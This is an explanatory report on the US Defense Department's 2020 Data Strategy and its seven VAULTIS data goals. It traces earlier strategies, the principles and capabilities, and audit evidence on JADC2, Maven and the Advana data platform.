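# The 2020 DoD Data Strategy and its VAULTIS goals

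## What the strategy is, and its principles and essential capabilities

The DoD Data Strategy is an eleven-page policy document, released on October 8, 2020, that sets out how the US Department of Defense (DoD, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) plans to manage, share and protect its data. It covers all of the department's data, on any system, and all of its major parts, which DoD calls components. These are the military departments, the combatant commands that run operations, the defense agencies and several headquarters offices. David Norquist, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the foreword. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer (CIO), was responsible for the Digital Modernization program, which includes the strategy. David Spirk, the chief data officer (CDO), took on implementing the strategy.

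Sources differ on when the strategy was released. Lopez, in *Warfighters, Decision-Makers at Center of DOD Data Strategy*, an article for DoD's news service, gives September, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Issues Strategy to Better Harness Data* gives October 8. The September date may come from the September 30 clearance stamp on the Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* of the strategy.

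A version of the text existed well before either date. Tom Sasala, CDO of the Department of the Navy, told a workshop in October 2019 that the final draft was nine pages long and that its substance had been settled for months, according to *DOD data strategy nearing release* (2019). Part of the delay came from cutting material. "We took all implementation details out of the strategy," Sasala said; each service, and the secretary's office, would write its own plan instead. The published version also leaves implementation to those plans, which helps explain many of its omissions.

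### The problem: data with many owners

DoD had no department-wide chief data officer until July 30, 2018, when Michael Conlin, a technologist from the private sector, took the post, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon hires first chief data officer*. In GovCIO Media's *Solving the Defense Department's Data Problems*, Conlin said DoD had two official registers of its business systems instead of the usual one. The register used for budgeting listed 1,800 systems for functions such as finance, human resources and real estate. "That's crazy talk," Conlin said. The number had grown because each business unit had long run its own affairs. Anyone who wanted a view across units needed permission from every system owner, which MeriTalk, covering the same talk, called a Herculean task. Units also brought their own figures to decisions and tried to outdo one another's. Conlin wanted a common store of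 data so that "nobody gets to bring their own data to the fight anymore."

Conlin, the Pentagon's first chief data officer (CDO), had authority over business data but not most warfighting data. In early 2020, Federal News Network's *Pentagon racing to establish new chief data officer within CIO's office* described DoD's data as spread across numerous IT systems and owned by many organizations within the department. Congress tried to fix this in the annual defense policy act for 2020, which gave the CDO access to all DoD data, including warfighting data, and responsibility for providing common data sets. The act also moved the CDO from the chief management officer's staff to that of the chief information officer (CIO). Only months before, in SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon's first CDO navigates the data challenges in government's largest organization* (2019), Conlin had called putting a CDO under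 a CIO "just failure mode" because he thought a CDO should report to whichever executive drives the organization's performance.

Deasy planned a CDO office of about ten people. Vergun (2020) reported in *DOD's Chief Data Officer Aims to Deliver Data Reform* that Spirk, until then CDO of US Special Operations Command, became DoD's CDO in June 2020. The new law had given the CDO much wider access to data but not ownership of it, and the components still ran the systems that held it.

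DoD's diagnosis in the strategy resembles Conlin's and goes further. The department admits that it has lacked the management needed to get trusted data to commanders and other decision-makers in real time. Its hardware and software often cannot exchange data directly, so people have to transfer it by hand (for example, by reading from one screen and typing into another), which takes time and introduces errors. The department also admits that it has too few people with data skills.

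### Earlier attempts

The 2020 strategy was DoD's first enterprisewide data strategy only in a narrow sense, though Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020) presented it that way. DoD's *Net-Centric Data Strategy* (2003) also applied to the whole department, including its intelligence functions. It followed an earlier effort, "data administration", to get every organization to agree on standard definitions and structures for each data element. By 2003 the department had concluded that this was too cumbersome for an organization of its size.

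The 2003 plan relied instead on metadata, which is data that describes other data, such as who produced it, what format it is in, what it means, and who may see it. The plan compared its system to a library. A metadata registry specifies what a catalog card must contain, a metadata catalog holds the completed cards, and a "shared space" is the shelving. Users search the cards and pull the data they need, even for uses the producer never foresaw. Standard vocabularies still mattered, but groups with common work, called "communities of interest", could agree on their own.

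The 2003 strategy aimed to make data visible, accessible, understandable, trusted and interoperable, to institutionalize data management, and to be responsive to users' needs. The first five aims reappear in 2020 among the seven goals known as VAULTIS (visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable, secure). Renner's *COI Lessons Learned*, a paper from the research organization MITRE, uses the same five to summarize the 2003 strategy. "Linked" and "secure" are new as goals, though security labels were part of the earlier plan. Trust also has a broader meaning in the 2020 strategy, where it includes managing data quality. In 2003 it meant that users could see where data came from and judge the source for themselves, and DoD left any further steps to improve accuracy outside the strategy.

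DoD followed up on the first strategy with *DoDD 8320.2* (2004), a binding directive that made it policy for data to be visible, accessible and understandable to any potential user in the department. The *Net-Centric Services Strategy* (2007) built on the same aims. Much of what DoD announced in 2020 had therefore been policy for at least sixteen years, and the department had probably not achieved it. Spirk's explanation, as ExecutiveGov reported, was that DoD had previously concentrated on networks and on moving packages of information, whereas it now wanted to start from the warfighter or senior leader who has a decision to make.

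### The vision, and what "data-centric" means

The strategy's vision is for DoD to become "a data-centric organization that uses data at speed and scale", both to gain an edge in operations and to work more efficiently. A footnote defines a data-centric environment as one in which data is the primary and permanent asset, separate from the systems and applications that use it, and open to many different tools.

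If an Army depot keeps its truck repair records inside a program written for its mechanics, a planner at another command who wants to know how many trucks will run next month has to ask for an export and work out what the column headings mean. The records may also become unreadable if the depot replaces the program. In a data-centric arrangement, the records exist independently of the programs that use them, with metadata attached, so they remain when a program is removed. The mechanics' program reads them, and so does the planner's, through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data from another.

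DoD calls it a core tenet of the strategy that people should stop regarding data as an IT asset and treat it as "an essential and integral part of the mission". An IT asset is something a technical office buys and maintains for everybody else. But weapons, sensors, test ranges and business systems all produce data that someone elsewhere may need to fight or manage. Most of the decisions that determine whether they can get it are made by people outside the IT office, such as those who write a weapon's requirements or approve its budget. In the foreword, Norquist therefore tells all DoD leaders to "treat data as a weapon system". Lopez reported Spirk's explanation that the weapon is the whole data ecosystem, which "fires the data" to the people who need it.

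The tenet that data is not an IT asset is in some tension with DoD's organization chart, because the official in charge of data now worked for the chief information officer. The strategy also relies on the CIO's powers over IT investment, policy and budgets to make components comply, though DoD could reasonably answer that those were the strongest powers available.

### The eight principles

DoD describes the principles as foundational to all its data work. They vary a good deal in how firmly they bind anyone.

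The principle that *data is a strategic asset* applies to the whole department and assigns no specific task to any office. Leaders are to plan for data with the effort they already put into personnel, weapon systems, supply chains and transportation, which should lead to faster and better-informed decisions.

*Collective data stewardship* assigns tasks through roles that DoD undertakes to fill. Data stewards set policies on who may have access to the data, how people may use it, and how good it has to be. Data custodians enforce those policies and promote the value of the data. Functional data managers carry out the policies and manage data quality day to day. For the truck records, a steward would decide that planners at other commands may read them, a custodian would make sure that every depot complied, and a functional data manager would track down the missing odometer readings.

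Under *data ethics*, the DoD CDO and other data leaders are to champion responsible use, and each component's CDO has to promote a culture of ethical use, backed by some form of oversight. DoD refers to the secretary of defense's February 2020 guidance on AI ethics, which includes a commitment to the Constitution and the law of war. The department extends the same concern to all data and analytics but supplies no separate ethical test.

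Under *data collection*, DoD must make it possible to capture data electronically when it is created, and to tag, store and catalog it immediately. It must also preserve the data's pedigree, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. When someone merges two data sets, the result needs the same treatment. DoD wants to automate as much of this as possible, since people make mistakes when they tag by hand. In practice, the people who design and run source systems, where data originates, are responsible for this work.

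The longest principle, *enterprise-wide data access and availability*, requires the largest change in behavior. Military and intelligence organizations traditionally share on the basis of "need to know", withholding information unless the person asking can show that their work requires it. DoD says it is moving to a "responsibility to provide", under which sharing is the default and the holder needs a reason to refuse. The acceptable reasons are legal requirements and DoD-wide policy, where security, privacy or ethics are at stake, so a component can't refuse because of its own rules or habits. Users, who include "non-person entities" (meaning software), must still have authorization. Leaders have to set the example, educate their organizations and enforce sharing.

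How far this goes depends on how officials read the security exception, which could exempt much of a defense department's data. The 2003 strategy had already called for making data available to any user except where policy, regulation or security limited it, so the change is also smaller than it sounds. Conlin had a more technical answer to the conflict between sharing and secrecy. In SiliconANGLE's *Q&A* (2019), he recalled the old complaint that security people would prefer nobody to touch anything. He argued that the conflict eases once an organization defends the data itself and the means of sharing it, and that officials can then agree on secure use as the aim.

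The principle *Data for artificial intelligence training* rests on DoD's expectation that its training data (the labeled examples from which developers build models) and the models themselves will become its most valuable digital assets. Components need to know what data and models others have, but a rival who obtained them would gain an advantage. The CDO, together with the components, is therefore to create a framework for governing models and their training data throughout their lifecycle, one that offers "protected visibility and responsible brokerage". DoD does not define either phrase. Presumably a component should be able to learn that a data set exists without everyone being able to open it, and somebody should arrange who gets to use it. The strategy includes no design or date for the framework.

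*Data fit for purpose* means quality data that users can find easily and understand in the context of its intended use. People often want data for a purpose its collectors never intended. Repair records that work well for scheduling mechanics may not show much about how trucks would hold up in combat. Producers and users both have to consider bias and ethical concerns, and sometimes a law or regulation dictates which source they must use. The executive summary reduces this principle to ethics and bias and leaves out quality.

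*Design for compliance* is the principle with by far the strongest penalties. It calls for new IT to automate the handling of information over its whole life, including security and official record-keeping. DoD warns that compliance with data policy will affect continued funding for future warfighting systems and will be "a gate for authorizations to operate", the formal approvals a system needs before it can run. Both measures directly affect program managers.

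### The four essential capabilities

The principles describe how DoD should behave. The essential capabilities are what it needs to reach any of its goals, and DoD explicitly leaves building them to later implementation plans.

*Architecture* is the overall design of systems and the connections between them. DoD wants an open architecture, supported by department-wide cloud computing, so that developers can quickly produce small applications and the military can change how it uses data faster than an adversary can adapt. The design should evolve in increments without interrupting current users' work, even when the system is very large.

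*Standards* are the agreed ways of representing, managing and exchanging data. DoD describes a family of standards, to be applied as early as practical in the life of the data, and prefers industry's open standards where suitable. The CDO is to work with the department's director of operational test and evaluation so that testers also check the data-related parts of new equipment. The word "family" is important given what happened to data administration. Spirk later ruled out "one data standard to rule them all" and said, in GovCIO Media's *DOD CDO Working on 'Data Decrees' Amid New Data Strategy*, that attempts to over-model had left DoD with "a ton of data debt", which is close to the lesson the department had drawn in 2003.

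*Governance* covers the policies, processes, measurements and oversight by which DoD controls data from creation to disposal. Disputes should be settled at the lowest level possible. The top governance body is a council of data officers, chaired by the DoD CDO, that sets priorities and oversees policies and standards. DoD calls it both the "CDO Council" and the "Data Council".

*Talent and culture* means training, recruiting and keeping people who can work with data, and persuading everyone else to use it. Conlin had complained of a culture of "experience-centric decision making", in which officials trusted their instincts. In March 2021, Spirk said this capability was taking more of his time than any of the other three (Vergun, 2021, *Official Explains DOD Data Strategy*).

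### How the parts fit together

The vision is the end state, and the principles guide every choice made toward it. The VAULTIS goals break the end state into properties that data should have, each with objectives for judging DoD's progress. The four capabilities support all the goals. To make the truck records visible, for example, DoD needs a catalog to list them in (architecture), an agreed way to describe them (standards), someone responsible for entering them (governance) and staff who know how to do it (talent and culture). Making the same records secure also requires all four.

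Deasy told reporters in July 2020 that policies and standards alone could not improve data quality (Janes, 2020), and the published strategy repeats the point almost word for word. DoD therefore chose to start with three focus areas, where it could try the principles on work already under way: joint all-domain operations (combat that combines land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), senior leader decision support, and business analytics. The rest of the implementation depends on the components, which are to write measurable plans using common terms and measures from the council, though the strategy sets no deadline for these plans.

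## The seven VAULTIS goals and what each requires

The DoD Data Strategy defines each of the seven VAULTIS goals by what a "consumer" (any person or program that uses data) can do with the data. The strategy has 34 objectives in all.

| Goal | The strategy's definition | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Consumers can locate the needed data | 5 |
| Accessible | Consumers can retrieve the data | 3 |
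| Understandable | Consumers can find descriptions of data to recognize the content, context, and applicability | 6 |
| Linked | Consumers can exploit complementary data elements through innate relationships | 2 |
| Trustworthy | Consumers can be confident in all aspects of data for decision-making | 5 |
| Interoperable | Consumers and producers have a common representation and comprehension of data | 5 |
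| Secure | Consumers know that data is protected from unauthorized use and manipulation | 8 |

No objective has a deadline or a numerical target, though a few are absolute, such as cataloging all of DoD's data sources. The number of objectives under a goal is a poor guide to its difficulty. Linked has the fewest, but it may be the hardest to achieve with old records.

### Visible and Accessible

Data is visible when authorized users can discover that it exists. DoD wants to list every data source in a catalog, set metadata standards that cover where shared data is and how to get it, and provide common services for publishing and searching. A catalog entry should quickly show users what kind of data it describes, where the data is, who is responsible for it and how to get it. The fifth objective, for DoD's governing bodies to make decisions from live displays of near-real-time data, looks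 out of place because it would take progress on all seven goals.

Stewards, custodians and functional data managers must all register their data. The Marine Corps gave this duty to specific people in December 2026. *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship* (Harper, 2026) describes a directive covering 26 data domains. "Associate data officers" manage the domains and appoint the stewards. The stewards must make approved data sets and their metadata discoverable and usable on shared platforms, and track the data's availability, quality and latency (the delay before it reaches users). DoD committed to assigning stewards in 2020, but the Marine Corps was still settling who should appoint them six years later.

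The Accessible goal covers how users retrieve data once they have found it. Its three objectives are to make data available through documented, standard APIs, to control access and sharing through reusable APIs, and to provide common platforms and services. DoD also wants systems to send data automatically to authorized users who are interested in it.

One reason to reuse interfaces is that developers have fewer of them to maintain. Ten systems that all exchange data need 45 links if developers build a separate one for each pair, but only ten APIs if each system has one that all the others can use.

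A documented API can still be proprietary, which gives a vendor some control over who connects to it. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks addressed this in May 2021 with five "data decrees". According to Defense One's *DOD issues 5 'data decrees'* (2021), she required machine-readable interfaces that are non-proprietary and "preferably open-source".

### Understandable and Linked

For the Understandable goal, DoD wants a common syntax (the form in which systems write a value, such as the order of day and month in a date), metadata that explains what the value means, and a comprehensive data dictionary that lists each data element with its agreed definition. Catalog entries should state the data's purpose, limitations and any restrictions on use, as well as its location and owner. DoD warns that people who analyze data without its context could make errors with "potentially fatal outcomes".

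One objective is for all of DoD to express data "in a standardized manner", which sounds close to the abandoned data administration effort. The difference may be the dictionary's vocabulary, which another objective describes as "controlled, yet flexible". DoD doesn't explain how much flexibility it would allow, and the earlier effort failed on that point.

Linked data lets users connect records about the same or related things across different sources. This goal has two objectives. The first is for DoD to use globally unique identifiers, which are codes that each refer to the same single item in every system. If a depot identifies a truck by its bumper number and the finance office uses its serial number, neither office can look up the other's records without a table that matches the two. A shared identifier makes the table unnecessary. The second objective is to adopt common metadata standards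 that allow users to join data sets.

New records can receive an identifier when they are created. Before old records can receive one, someone has to work out which of them describe the same truck, and DoD offers no method for doing so.

### Trustworthy and Interoperable

Under the Trustworthy goal, DoD worries that people who doubt their data will decide late or not at all. It wants metadata on protection, lineage and pedigree to stay attached to data throughout its life, though it does not distinguish lineage from pedigree. It also calls for master data management, which means keeping one agreed record for each important thing, such as a supplier or a weapon, and having other systems refer to that record. Another objective is that DoD's budget requests should draw on evidence from data, which has more to do with using data than with trusting it.

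Only one of the 34 objectives deals directly with techniques for assessing and improving data quality. DoD expanded on it in the 2023 successor to the strategy, the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which divides quality into accuracy, completeness, conformity, consistency, uniqueness, integrity and timeliness, with sample questions for data owners under each. For accuracy, for example, they should ask how often values match reality and whether the error is tolerable for the intended purpose.

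Interoperability can be syntactic, meaning one system can read another's messages, or semantic, meaning both systems also interpret those messages the same way. If one system sends an altitude of 3,000 in feet and another reads it as meters, they have syntactic but not semantic interoperability. DoD therefore wants all systems, including those of coalition partners, to have exchange specifications, which are documents that define the format and meaning of the data passed between systems.

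The department does not expect everyone to use the same format. One objective is to translate data rapidly between formats without losing the precision or accuracy a mission depends on. Rounding a position to the nearest kilometer during translation might be harmless in a supply report but disastrous in a targeting message.

Elsewhere in the strategy, DoD admits that fixing many older systems would cost more than it is worth, and it emphasizes buying interoperable systems in future. That is hard to reconcile with an objective covering "all systems". A 2013 DoD instruction made a similar allowance. It kept the five data aims of the 2003 strategy but did not require anyone to retrofit existing systems. If old systems stay in service for decades, such allowances could leave much of DoD's data outside the goals for just as long.

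Isolation also has organizational causes. *Implementing the DoD's Digital Data Strategy for Acquisition and Sustainment* (Nix, Beanblossom and colleagues, 2024), a DoD-sponsored study of the offices that buy and maintain equipment, describes most of the work there as "isolated and not interoperable". The services and agencies had many strategies, platforms and local successes, but nobody was coordinating them.

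### Secure

DoD calls protecting data "a minimum barrier to entry" for future combat and weapon systems. The protection has to cover data in storage, in transit and in use by an application.

The main technique DoD names is attribute-based access control. In a simpler arrangement, an administrator keeps a list of the accounts that may open a file. With attribute-based control, software checks facts about the user and the data against a rule each time someone asks for access. A rule might admit any logistics planner with a secret clearance who works for a US command. A planner who moves to another job loses access as soon as the personnel record changes, and a newcomer gains it without anyone editing a list.

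The Secure goal depends on accurate labels, so several of its eight objectives concern security markings. One is to bind handling restrictions to data "in an immutable manner", so that they stay with the data when it moves to another system. DoD does not explain how officials would correct a wrong label or lower a classification once the binding is immutable. Other objectives call for software that prevents accidental disclosure and for full audits of who obtained data, what they did with it and how they disposed of it.

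### An invented example: counting missiles

Suppose a planner wants to know how many missiles of one type a depot holds. The depot's warehouse system records 40, because it counts crates of 12 missiles each. An ammunition accounting system records the same stock as 480, because it counts individual missiles.

A program that adds the raw figures gets 40 + 480 = 520, which isn't a count of anything. Meeting the Understandable goal would prevent this error, because each record's metadata would give the unit and the size of a crate. Meeting the Interoperable goal would let software make the conversion automatically, because the exchange specification would include the unit with the number.

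With the units fixed, the program calculates 40 × 12 = 480, adds the other 480 and reports 960. This error is more dangerous than the first because the figure is twice the real stock but looks plausible. The Linked goal prevents it. If both records carry the same unique identifier for the stock, the program can treat them as two descriptions of the same stock and report 480. Matching totals alone would not justify this, because two separate stocks could each contain 480 missiles, making 960 correct.

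Now suppose the depot issues two crates and only the warehouse system records it. That system shows 38 crates, or 456 missiles, while the accounting system still shows 480. The planner can see from the shared identifier that the two records conflict, but not which one to believe. The Trustworthy goal addresses this. Lineage metadata would show when each system last updated its figure, and under master data management DoD would already have chosen one of the two as the official record.

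The Visible and Accessible goals let the planner find and retrieve the records. But before the two crates left, a planner who could find only one record, and knew its unit, would have got the right answer. The double count became possible when both records were visible but not linked. A department that opens up its data faster than it links it could therefore make some of its totals less accurate.

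The Secure goal determines whether this planner should see the total at all, and it prevents anyone else from altering the figures.

### How the goals depend on each other, and where they conflict

As with the missile count, partial progress can mislead people. The Department of Defense says in its 2023 strategy that poor data makes the VAULTIS framework useless, and that even excellent data is of limited value for analysis and AI if it does not fit the framework. Some goals also have overlapping requirements. The catalog that makes data visible contains the descriptions that make it understandable, and the access rules that make it secure depend on the same kind of tagging as the links between records.

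The sharpest conflict is between wide access and security. The "responsibility to provide" calls for broad sharing, but every copy, connection and authorized user gives an adversary another possible route to the data. DoD's main way of addressing this is attribute-based control. If the department can decide precisely who sees what, it can share more, because it no longer has to restrict access to an entire system to protect a few records.

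That answer is weaker against aggregation, in which harmless pieces of data become sensitive when combined. The stock of one type of missile at one depot may not reveal much, but the total across all depots would give an adversary a fair idea of how long the United States could keep firing. An access rule that checks each record separately could approve every request and still let a user assemble the total.

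*Information Environment* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), illustrates the problem with a hypothetical aircraft carrier. By combining press releases, news reports, social media posts and ship coordinates, an attacker could project the carrier's route and target it with drones, or sabotage it in port. GAO adds that AI makes such aggregation faster and more accurate.

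GAO studied publicly accessible information and excluded the security of DoD's own network, so its report is not evidence of leaks from internal catalogs. The same reasoning still applies inside the network, where the data is more detailed and progress on VAULTIS makes it easier to combine. But DoD can screen its internal users and audit what they do.

DoD anticipated the risk. One of the Secure objectives is for data stewards to review classification criteria regularly and test compliance, so that aggregation does not cause security problems. But the most revealing combinations may draw on several kinds of data, and a steward usually looks after only one. A steward for ammunition records cannot easily foresee what they would reveal when combined with someone else's shipping schedules.

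Access can also conflict with trust. The Marine Corps directive makes two shared platforms, the Pentagon's War Data Platform and the Navy department's Jupiter, the default destination for the service's data. A unit needs a waiver to connect an original source directly to any other application. Harper reports that the waiver process is meant to keep lineage, meaning and quality consistent across platforms. Direct connections are often the quickest way to get data, but each can produce another copy that eventually no longer matches the original. The Marine Corps has accepted some delay to limit this.

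### How much the goals tell a program office

The people who have to apply these goals often work in program offices, which buy and maintain particular systems. DoD's later guidance gives them more help than the 2020 text did. The 2023 strategy has assessment questions for each VAULTIS goal, such as whether users can discover who is responsible for a data product. DoD also reissued Instruction 5000.82, its rules for buying digital technology, that year. A Pentagon spokesman said in DefenseScoop's *DOD CIO updates guidance for buying digital technologies* that the new version turned the data decrees into formal policy for buyers.

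Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether guidance of this kind is specific enough to act on. They examined DoD's Software Acquisition Pathway, the procedure the department requires for software programs, and related rules, but did not assess the 2020 strategy. The related rules on data governance included Instruction 5000.82 and the 2023 strategy, under which components are to assess their data using VAULTIS.

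Studying real programs would have taken years and required internal documents, so Lugo and Davis used policy scenario analysis. They invented an AI program that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. They then took it through the planning phase and checked whether the rules specified what staff had to write, decide or review at each point. For comparison, they did the same with an invented flight planner that uses conventional software to find fuel-efficient routes. A gap in the rules that appeared only for the AI program was probably specific to AI.

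They rated the guidance on five concerns. "Explicit" meant it contained a direct instruction, such as a required item in a plan. "Partial" meant it was relevant but too general for different offices to apply consistently, and "absent" meant it contained nothing useful. Testing was rated explicit. Data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight were rated partial.

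The rules firmly required programs to protect data and negotiate the government's rights to use it. They did not require a program's plans to state where its training data came from, how accurate the labels had to be, or how the office would track versions of a data set. An office could follow the rules, field a working system and later find that it could not retrain the model. The flight planner avoided this problem because its data on weather, airspace and aircraft performance came from established providers with known owners and update schedules.

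These ratings are the judgment of one author, the one with defense acquisition experience, so there is no second set to compare them with. The study also ends at the planning stage, and a capable program office might well fill the gaps on its own, so the study is better evidence of what DoD's rules require than of what programs do.

Even so, the three missing rules are a useful check on VAULTIS. The 2020 goals cover provenance, since one of the Trustworthy objectives calls for lineage and pedigree metadata, but the later rules did not make this a required part of a program's plan. The 2023 strategy's only test for labels is whether they are appropriate for large-scale analysis, with no threshold for accuracy. None of the 34 objectives mentions versions of a data set. If analysts corrected thousands of labels after a model was trained, an office without version records might not be able to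 tell which labels had been used in training, even if its data met every VAULTIS definition.

Lugo and Davis propose that every AI program's data strategy include an "AI Data Annex" that sets out expectations for the program's training and evaluation data. Reviewers could then check for those details before the program moves from planning to development.

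## The three focus areas in practice: JADC2 and Advana

DoD chose its three focus areas so it could learn quickly from work already under way. Each area also had a powerful sponsor, which probably mattered to a CDO who had a small staff and did not own the data.

The secretary of defense had told the Joint Staff and the military departments to develop new ways of coordinating their forces in joint all-domain operations. The Department of Defense wanted clear data standards and interoperability requirements for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), its effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services.

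For senior leader decision support, the deputy secretary and others had asked for clear, quantifiable measures to help them manage the department. Data officials were to supply current data and tools to analyze and display it, so that leaders could use live, interactive data instead of static slides. Slides go out of date, and a leader who doubts a figure on one has to send staff to check it.

In business analytics, the Comptroller, DoD's chief financial officer, was leading an effort to gather and display data on budgets, procurement, inventory, logistics and personnel. DoD planned to draw on this experience when it wrote policies on matters such as which sources are authoritative and how to label metadata. It also hoped to move all its business analysts to one platform. The result was Advana, which also serves senior leaders, so its record is relevant to both business analytics and senior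 leader decision support.

### JADC2: the problem and the plan

Analysts in a military operations center read data from many systems on many screens and type what they need into another system, a routine known as "swivel chair" analysis, according to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025). They do this partly because the systems hold data at different classification levels and in different formats. DoD had complained of the same manual copying in the strategy, but in a command center the delay can determine whether a commander acts before the enemy does.

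In 2020, DoD planned mainly to avoid adding to the problem by requiring interoperable data, upgradable software and cloud readiness in every future purchase. It also planned to use the Joint Staff's JADC2 exercises to find gaps in the data and decide which mattered most. For each gap, officials would change the hardware, the software or the way units operate, or accept the risk.

### What GAO found

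GAO's review is the best public evidence of how this went. Between December 2022 and April 2025, its auditors read planning documents and interviewed officials from the services, all 11 combatant commands and the team that coordinates the effort. They did not test the systems. DoD had by then renamed the effort CJADC2, adding "Combined" for allies.

DoD had made limited progress on buying interoperable systems. GAO found in January 2025 that several weapons programs made too little use of open designs, partly because DoD gave them too little incentive. Proprietary APIs still restricted the government's ability to connect software nearly four years after Hicks's decree against them. Officials said they were making progress on this with CJADC2 vendors.

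The experiments went better. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which DoD created in 2022, had run twelve Global Information Dominance Experiments, about one every three months, on operational networks with live data. (Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.) In one case, the CDAO joined two large data systems so that planners could see at once whether supplies would support a proposed operation. Planners at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had previously pieced this together from separate documents and slides. The command also told GAO that techniques from an experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day.

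But few of the lessons reached other organizations. GAO warned that commands could spend time on problems that others had already solved. DoD had picked its focus areas to generate lessons quickly, so the strategy's own method had failed here. Several commands also could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2, and the Air Force, Army and Navy each had a separate program. GAO blamed the lack of a framework to guide investments and measure progress.

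GAO judged that overly restrictive classification significantly hindered data sharing. Officials sometimes mark data that allies need as closed to all foreigners, and the marking can be hard to change later. The military departments' authority to classify data does not extend to arranging transfers between classification levels, which officials blamed for some of the longest delays. The officials GAO spoke with did not know of anyone working on a solution, and CJADC2's leaders said such challenges were outside their responsibility.

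They had a point, and GAO agreed that classification policy needed attention from more senior leaders. But their answer shows a weakness in the "responsibility to provide". DoD had let components withhold data for security reasons, and the people running its most prominent data-sharing effort had no authority to question how components used that exception.

GAO recommended that DoD establish a framework for investment, share lessons more widely, and identify and address the main obstacles. DoD agreed, but thought an existing management process could provide the framework. All three recommendations were still open in July 2026. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that DoD started a pilot in October to manage classification with AI. The memo announcing the pilot attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures.

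In July 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025) found progress in sharing data with allies, but also that the Air Force was building the connections to partner networks without clearly defined standards for a first release or for full operation.

### The Maven Smart System

By 2026 the Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by Palantir, had become central to CJADC2. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes how an operator uses it. AI models examine live video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The operator checks the label, selects the target and compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Maven has removed much of the manual data transfer from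 targeting, which Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, said used to require people to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

Use of Maven grew quickly during the 2026 war with Iran. According to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Stanley said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which he called "data-centric warfare." These figures come from officials responsible for the technology. They are good evidence of speed and adoption, but not that the data was accurate or the targets well chosen.

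In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget, and moved its oversight to the CDAO. DoD then requested $2.3 billion for fiscal 2027 for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Marine Corps began a large expansion of its Maven licenses on October 1.

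Maven achieves some of the strategy's aims differently. In 2020 DoD wanted new systems to follow common standards, so that any authorized program could use their data. Maven brings data from many incompatible systems into a platform owned by one company, Palantir. This is much faster than replacing the systems, but it makes DoD depend on that company. Officials from several organizations told GAO they feared this kind of dependence, citing one contractor's AI software that the CDAO used in experiments. Palantir says that outside software can send data to Maven and read data from it, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

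DoD has already had this trouble with another supplier, Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Maven's language-model features ran on Anthropic's Claude. After a 2026 dispute with the company over restrictions on Claude's use, DoD ordered its vendors to remove the model. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on another model.

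Stanley said in September 2026 that the department was "really good" at tactical uses, but not at understanding its whole data architecture or connecting supply chains and logistics back to procurement. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that he had also said the war showed the need for a better view of munitions stocks. Before 2020, the Comptroller's effort had set out to gather inventory and logistics data, among other data.

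### Advana

The strategy does not name Advana, but the Comptroller's effort it describes is almost certainly the same program. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the chief financial officer's unit set up Advana, short for "advancing analytics", because staff struggled to pull data from mostly incompatible business systems. A December 2017 law had required DoD to build a repository for analyzing its business operations.

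Advana receives data from source systems through interfaces ranging from cloud services to file transfers and email. It is meant to convert the data to a common format and sort it by function, such as logistics or readiness, so users can search and combine it. By May 2025, Advana held about 65.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). The audit counted 437 source systems, 50 of them financial, from at least 55 organizations.

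In January 2026 the deputy secretary split Advana into three programs because its architecture had become too complex. Under the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), the War Data Platform took over the core data layer, Advana for Financial Management supports the department's financial audit, and a third program moves or closes the remaining applications.

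### The Inspector General's audit

The Inspector General's auditors examined whether DoD had controls to ensure that non-financial data arrived in Advana accurate, complete and on time. They worked from July 2024 to November 2025, before the split, and published their findings in May 2026. They chose 20 controls from a federal security catalog and assessed 16 across the whole platform. For the other four, they closely reviewed three source systems, including the Global Decision Support System.

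They rated 15 controls effective and five ineffective, but ten of the 15 effective controls only required DoD to have written policies and procedures. The five ineffective controls included those for checking incoming data and reporting errors, which matter most to anyone relying on the data.

The CDAO had no data sharing agreement for 78 of the 387 non-financial systems. These agreements set out who must check transfers, report errors and fix them. The Global Decision Support System had been connected for almost three years before an agreement was put in place during the audit.

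The auditors also examined the access forms of all 29 users whose privileges let them change interface settings or affect how data is processed, and found faults in 26. Signatures were missing from 23 forms, and 14 forms for contractors had expired, one in May 2019. Some of those contractors may still have needed access, but the auditors did not check.

Advana had no platform-wide validation checks for non-financial data. A validation check rejects or flags values that cannot be right, such as letters in a column for quantities. Users of the three systems examined in detail had written their own checks, but the auditors could not assume that others had. System owners received warnings about failed transfers only if they had signed up for them, and the CDAO had not told owners how to sign up.

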